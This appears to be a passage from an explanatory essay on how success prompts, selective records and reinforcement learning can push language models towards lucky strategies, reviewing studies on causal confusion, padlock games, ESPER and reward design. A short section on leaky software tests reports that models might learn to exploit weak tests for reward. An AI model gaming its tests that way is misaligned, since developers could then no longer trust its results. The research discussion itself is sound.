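Plainly claiming success raises the average payoff in all three cases, even when most steady successes are missing. A researcher who compared only the first two prompts could therefore conclude that success prompts are harmless. The harm from selective reporting is visible only when comparing records, where the payoff under the same success prompt falls from 0.83 to 0.67. Claiming a top payoff is harmful with any record, because only gamblers ever earn one.

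The version with missing failures could also show whether a model imitates or calculates. An imitator given the success prompt would gamble 25% of the time. A model that treated the reported success rates as accurate would always gamble. A model that corrected for the missing failures would choose the steady plan.

The researchers would have to score each choice by its true average payoff, because scoring it by how it happened to turn out would bring luck back into the results. They would also need many samples, such as about 2,000 choices with each prompt to tell a 25% rate of gambling from a 29% rate.

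A control version could give every business with the same plan the same payoff. If a success prompt still changed the model's choices, luck could not be the reason. Another version could replace the claim of success with a claim that the founder was an expert, to separate the effect of promising a result from the effect of assigning a role.

A cheaper version would put a sample of the histories in the prompt instead of training new models. Nakayashiki's main experiment used more than 120,000 model requests and cost $543. The prompt version could include the strongest current models, but it would test how they use the stories in the prompt, not what they learned in training. Only the version with controlled training text could trace a choice back to the stories that people left out.

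## Whether wider knowledge and later training can separate skill from luck

Premise 4 is that neither the rest of the training text nor any later training corrects any bias towards lucky strategies that a success prompt introduces. The premise is probably false for tasks that a computer can check in seconds, because developers can let a model try them repeatedly and reward the methods that work on average. It is harder to dismiss for tasks with slow and noisy results, such as running a business.

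### Hidden causes in a fixed body of text

The causal-confusion argument concerns hidden causes that affect both people's choices and the results, as sunshine does in the example of shorts and ice cream. Pure luck affects only the results. If a recession hits half of the founders who try a plan, for reasons unrelated to the plan, we can still learn from a complete record how often the plan works.

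The record misleads when a hidden factor influenced both the choice and the outcome. Suppose a founder doubles her staff because she privately knows that a large customer is about to sign. Readers see a bold expansion followed by success, but those who copy it won't have the customer.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains how a predictor goes wrong in such cases. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records that leave out what the expert knew can only pick a box at random, so it has a 50% chance of finding the prize. But everyone in its training data who opened a box found the prize, so the model predicts with certainty that it will too.

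This kind of mistake can persist despite bad results. *Shaking the foundations* also describes a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays off 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert tries a machine at random and loses. The probability that this machine is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the probability rises to 33% instead. In two of three sample runs, a model that did this settled on a wrong machine. A model that learned only from the payoffs found the best machine in all three.

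Asking for success causes a similar error, according to Ortega and colleagues. Reaching a goal depends partly on hidden circumstances, so conditioning a model on success also raises the probability it gives to favourable circumstances. If the prompt includes the founder's success, the model gives a higher probability to the founder having a large customer, and so to a plan that relies on one. The error is small when the visible text already reveals the relevant circumstances, so describing the user's actual situation in the prompt should reduce it.

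More text of the same kind does not remove the error. To correct it, a teacher would have to show what the expert would do after each of the model's own choices, but a fixed record shows only what followed the expert's choices. Finding another episode that begins with the model's choice does not help, because the expert may have made that choice under different hidden circumstances. The model would need assumptions about the hidden causes, and Ortega and colleagues did not know how to build those assumptions in.

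Critics of the causal-confusion argument think a large model could infer many hidden causes by itself. It could learn from discussions of cause and effect, and it could infer an unseen common cause from the way shorts, sunscreen and ice cream go together. One critic added that false shortcuts fail somewhere in a large and varied dataset, so a model that compresses the data well should eventually drop them. The argument's proponents replied that a model can generate hypotheses about hidden causes, but identifying the correct ones requires labels or experiments.

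Luck may be easier to correct for than a hidden customer. The correction requires only how often a plan fails for the people who try it, which text sometimes reports, and doesn't depend on identifying which founders were lucky.

### Learning to experiment by reading

An experiment in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) supported the critics' view. The researchers trained a neural network only to imitate records of an expert solving small causal puzzles. Each puzzle had five variables, connected in a new way. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see its effects, then received a target variable and made the change that would raise it most.

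In the training records, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E. The network ran its own experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E so far. That rule resembles copying a lucky success, because the values varied partly by chance.

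Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, on puzzles about objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these features secretly determined which object earned a reward. The model could change an object to make it unique in one feature, then check whether it earned the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the secret feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could solve puzzles that depended on the third feature, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

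These results weaken the claim that a model trained on text can only learn correlations. A scientific paper describes an experiment, and the data remain experimental when somebody else reads them. The same is true of a programmer's account of finding a bug. Founders' memoirs contain less experimental evidence because a founder usually changes many things at once and gets only one result.

The network could also experiment on each new puzzle before choosing, which a chatbot can't do when it writes a business plan in a single reply. Follow-up tests showed that watching without intervening was not enough. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with interactive training to learn more robust causal strategies than models that only read.

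Later benchmarks try to rule out easier explanations for success on such tasks. *CausaLab* (2026) creates a new hidden causal system for every episode, so a model can't succeed by reciting causal facts from its training text. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a limited number of interventions, and also scores random guesses made without any data. A model that scores about the same as the random guesses has not shown that it can discover causes. Both benchmarks test whether models can investigate a system, which is a different skill from discounting luck in a success story.

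### Why fresh attempts help

Critics of the causal-confusion argument also suggested that a confused model would fail when it first acted, and then learn from its failures. Proponents thought this depended on the type of training. Training the model to predict a new fixed dataset might only replace old misleading correlations with new ones, whereas training it on live interaction might fix the problem.

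Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* with a game in which a padlock has 15 switches. The experts in the training data always knew the code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, but the correct settings for the other five were random, so the model could learn only those ten settings. After setting the five random switches, the model still predicted that the padlock would open, because it had always opened for the experts.

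Douglas and colleagues then trained the model on its own games, labelling each one a failure if the padlock stayed shut. This reduced a measure of the model's false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of correct solutions barely rose, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the code changes every game and practice could not give the model the experts' hidden knowledge.

Fresh attempts can also correct excessive caution, as another of their games shows. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and all other sequences lose. If the people in the data play at random, only a quarter of the sequences that start with a diamond win, so two thirds of the winning sequences start with a heart.

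A model that imitates these winners starts with a diamond only a third of the time, but it would win every game it starts that way, because it always continues with more diamonds. If it then imitates the winners of its own games, the share of diamond starts rises to 50%, then to 67% and 80% in later rounds. A success prompt corresponds only to the first round of imitation, so it can undervalue plans that most people ruin later, such as one that requires years of careful bookkeeping.

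Russo's Lemma 5.1 connects this process to reinforcement learning. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's adjustable parameters, with current values $\theta_0$ and current policy $\pi_0$. The loss $\ell_{\pi_0}$ measures how badly a policy predicts the actions in the successful attempts of $\pi_0$, and $\rho$ is the success rate. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho(\pi_\theta) = -\rho(\pi_0)\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\pi_0}(\pi_\theta) \qquad \text{when } \theta = \theta_0$$

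The left side is the policy gradient, the direction in which small changes raise the success rate fastest. The right side is a positive number times the direction of a small training step towards imitating the model's own successes. A small step of success conditioning on fresh attempts therefore points the same way as a standard reinforcement learning step.

Failures affect training even though the model never imitates them, because a plan that fails more often supplies fewer of the successes the model does imitate. Suppose a model tries the steady plan and the gamble from the earlier examples equally often, and they succeed 90% and 30% of the time. The steady plan then accounts for 75% of the successes, so a small training step that imitates them makes the model more likely to choose that plan. In the written record that omitted nine in ten steady successes, gambles made up 77% of the successes,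 so the same step would make the model more likely to gamble. Fresh attempts avoid this bias because the training program counts every success, including unremarkable ones.

The lemma applies only to the first step on each set of attempts. As Russo explains, once the model has changed, further steps on the same data move it towards the policy that imitates the original successes. That policy would follow the steady plan 75% of the time.

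If the reward is the actual payoff instead of a yes-or-no label, the same kind of training raises the average payoff, and large losses count in full. If success means exceeding a threshold that only the gamble can exceed, the model would still learn to gamble.

### Where training can still reward lucky answers

*F-GRPO* (2026) describes a typical training method for reasoning models, in which a model answers each question several times and is rewarded only for a correct final answer. With few attempts, chance can make the worse approach look better. If a model tries two approaches four times each, and they work 60% and 50% of the time, the worse one will succeed more often in about 26% of comparisons. Over thousands of questions, most of these errors cancel out.

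Errors that recur every time do not cancel out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites a finding that random errors in up to 15% of rewards do little harm to training. It then examines the persistent errors of real software tests.

Zhang trained two versions of a small coding model that differed only in their rewards. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105. The weak original tests inflated the first version's reward by 8.4 percentage points. But the two versions ended only 0.2 points apart on new exercises, and wrong programs that passed did not become more common during training. Base models already made the same errors, so training seems to have preserved existing mistakes rather than taught new ones. Zhang used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. Larger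 models might learn to exploit the tests.

Mathematics is a closer parallel to lucky success, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check the reasoning behind correct answers from three other models. Between 20% and 40% of these answers relied on guesses, unjustified leaps or other invalid steps. During reinforcement learning, one model's accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

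Not all of this is luck. Training should favor sound reasoning that is right three times in five over a guess that is right one time in five. Guessing becomes more common only on questions where the model has no better method, and flawed reasoning was most common on questions that the model usually got wrong. A shortcut that reliably produces the right answer does not depend on luck, and a reward for the final answer does not discourage it. The steady 30% may partly reflect such shortcuts.

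Ding and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the rewards. A correct answer earned 1 if its reasoning was sound and 0 if it was flawed, while a wrong answer earned −1. Training compares each answer with the average for its question, so a score of 0 counts as good while most attempts are wrong and as bad once most are right. The model can use shortcuts early but has to replace them later. This improved results on two mathematics competitions and a science exam. The method depends on a reliable judge of reasoning, but many of the models they tested as judges flagged trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions.

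When outcomes depend on chance, the details of the training method can make a model overconfident. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict yes-or-no results in synthetic data and real biological experiments. The popular algorithm GRPO produced probabilities that were too extreme, while two other algorithms produced accurate ones. The cause was a step in GRPO that rescales the rewards for each question to have the same spread, and removing that step fixed the problem.

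Rescaling scores can make a model overconfident. As a simplified example, suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and a model makes several forecasts on each occasion. Training favours the higher forecasts when the event happens and the lower ones when it doesn't. If rescaling gives every occasion equal weight, the higher forecasts are favoured more often and the model drifts towards 100%. Without rescaling, a suitable scoring rule penalises confident forecasts more heavily when they are wrong, and the upward and downward pressures balance at 70%.

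Biologists can at least run many experiments, but business plans take years to produce a result. Distinguishing a plan that works 60% of the time from one that works 50% would take nearly 400 businesses per plan by the usual statistical standards. Developers can have people or other models rate plans instead, but a rater sees only the text and may reward a plan for sounding like a famous success. Habits that models learn on tasks with checkable results might carry over to business advice, but none of these studies tested that.

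### Conditioning on what the actor controls

Another way to deal with luck is to change the condition. ESPER, the method by Paster and colleagues that replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar behaviour, has three phases:

1. One neural network sorts the recorded episodes into groups, while a second network uses the groups to help predict how the environment will respond. The first network learns to make the groups informative about the agent's actions but useless for the second network's predictions.
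2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. A policy learns which actions went with which average return. The operator then asks for a high average.

In the example with two gambling machines and a safe action, the ideal groups would each contain one action, with averages of −5, −2.5 and 1. An agent conditioned on an average of 1 always takes the safe action, because the second machine's winning plays are now grouped with its losing plays.

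Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with CQL, the conventional algorithm that solved the gambling task. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to use the rightmost column 20% of the time. In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle, the agent earned a reward of 1 for making a tile worth 128. The table shows each method's best average return, with the standard deviation over three training runs in brackets. The highest possible average is 1 in every task.

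| Method | Gambling | Connect Four | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | −0.02 (0.24) | 0.8 (0.07) | 0.57 (0.05) |
| CQL | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.61 (0.05) | 0.7 (0.09) |
| ESPER | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.99 (0.03) | 0.81 (0.06) |

ESPER did best or tied for best in all three. Its lead in Connect Four is uncertain in size, because elsewhere the paper reports no more than 0.2 for return conditioning in that game. Unlike return conditioning, ESPER also came closer to its targets as the data grew. However, it needs a good model of the environment, and its results can vary with how the first phase happens to group the episodes.

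Yang and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. ESPER does not account for rewards that vary by chance when the next state doesn't reveal them. It also merges very different behaviours if their average returns are equal. Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, gives each episode a label $z$ that describes the agent's future behaviour, and requires that

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid h_t, s_t, a_t) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

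Here $r_t$ is the reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the next state and $h_t$ is everything that happened before the current state and action. MI is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. The label may therefore contain information about what the agent will do, but not about whether it will be lucky.

To choose an action, the program draws many possible labels, estimates the average return for each and follows the one with the highest estimate. In the example with a good slot machine that few people play, this method came close to the best possible result at every setting tested. Unlike Decision Transformer, it also learned reasonable routes across the slippery ice from the poorest data.

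Yang and colleagues prove that these estimated averages are correct if the model learns perfectly and outcomes appear in the record as often as they occur in the real environment. Selective reporting violates the second condition. These methods correct for lucky wins by averaging them with the losses, so the record must include the losses.

### Asking for the average result

Someone using a chatbot cannot retrain it with ESPER but can ask for something similar. They could ask which plan gives the best average result for everyone who tries it, and how often that plan fails, instead of asking for "the plan that made a billionaire".

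Researchers have tested only parts of this idea. The expected-value instruction in the slot-machine game and the request that agents judge decisions by what they knew beforehand both helped on average, but neither experiment tested whether such wording improves advice based on what a model learned in training.

Suppose again that success is worth 1 with the steady plan and 2 with the gamble. The table shows what a model would infer, and how it could go wrong, if it took each written record at face value.

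| Record | Steady plan: average payoff and failure rate | Gamble: average payoff and failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 and 10% | 0.60 and 70% |
| Most failures missing | 0.99 and 1% | 1.62 and 19% |
| Most steady successes missing | 0.47 and 53% | 0.60 and 70% |

Asking for the best average leads to the steady plan when the record is complete, but to the gamble with either selective record. The supposedly safer prompt can therefore do worse than a plain claim of success. For example, when most failures are missing, imitating the successes would still lead to the steady plan 75% of the time.

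The failure rate is the more robust figure in this example, because the gamble fails more often in all three records. But choosing by failure rate alone would favour a plan that reliably earns almost nothing, so the user needs both figures. The user can put them in the prompt, ideally from a source that counts everyone who tried, such as a business registry.

A user could also imitate Dichotomy of Control by asking for ten plans, having the model estimate the average result of each and picking the highest. This can favor a plan whose estimate is too high by luck. If all ten plans are equally good and the estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error, on average. Estimating the chosen plan's result a second time would only partly help, since the model may repeat errors it learned from its training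 text.
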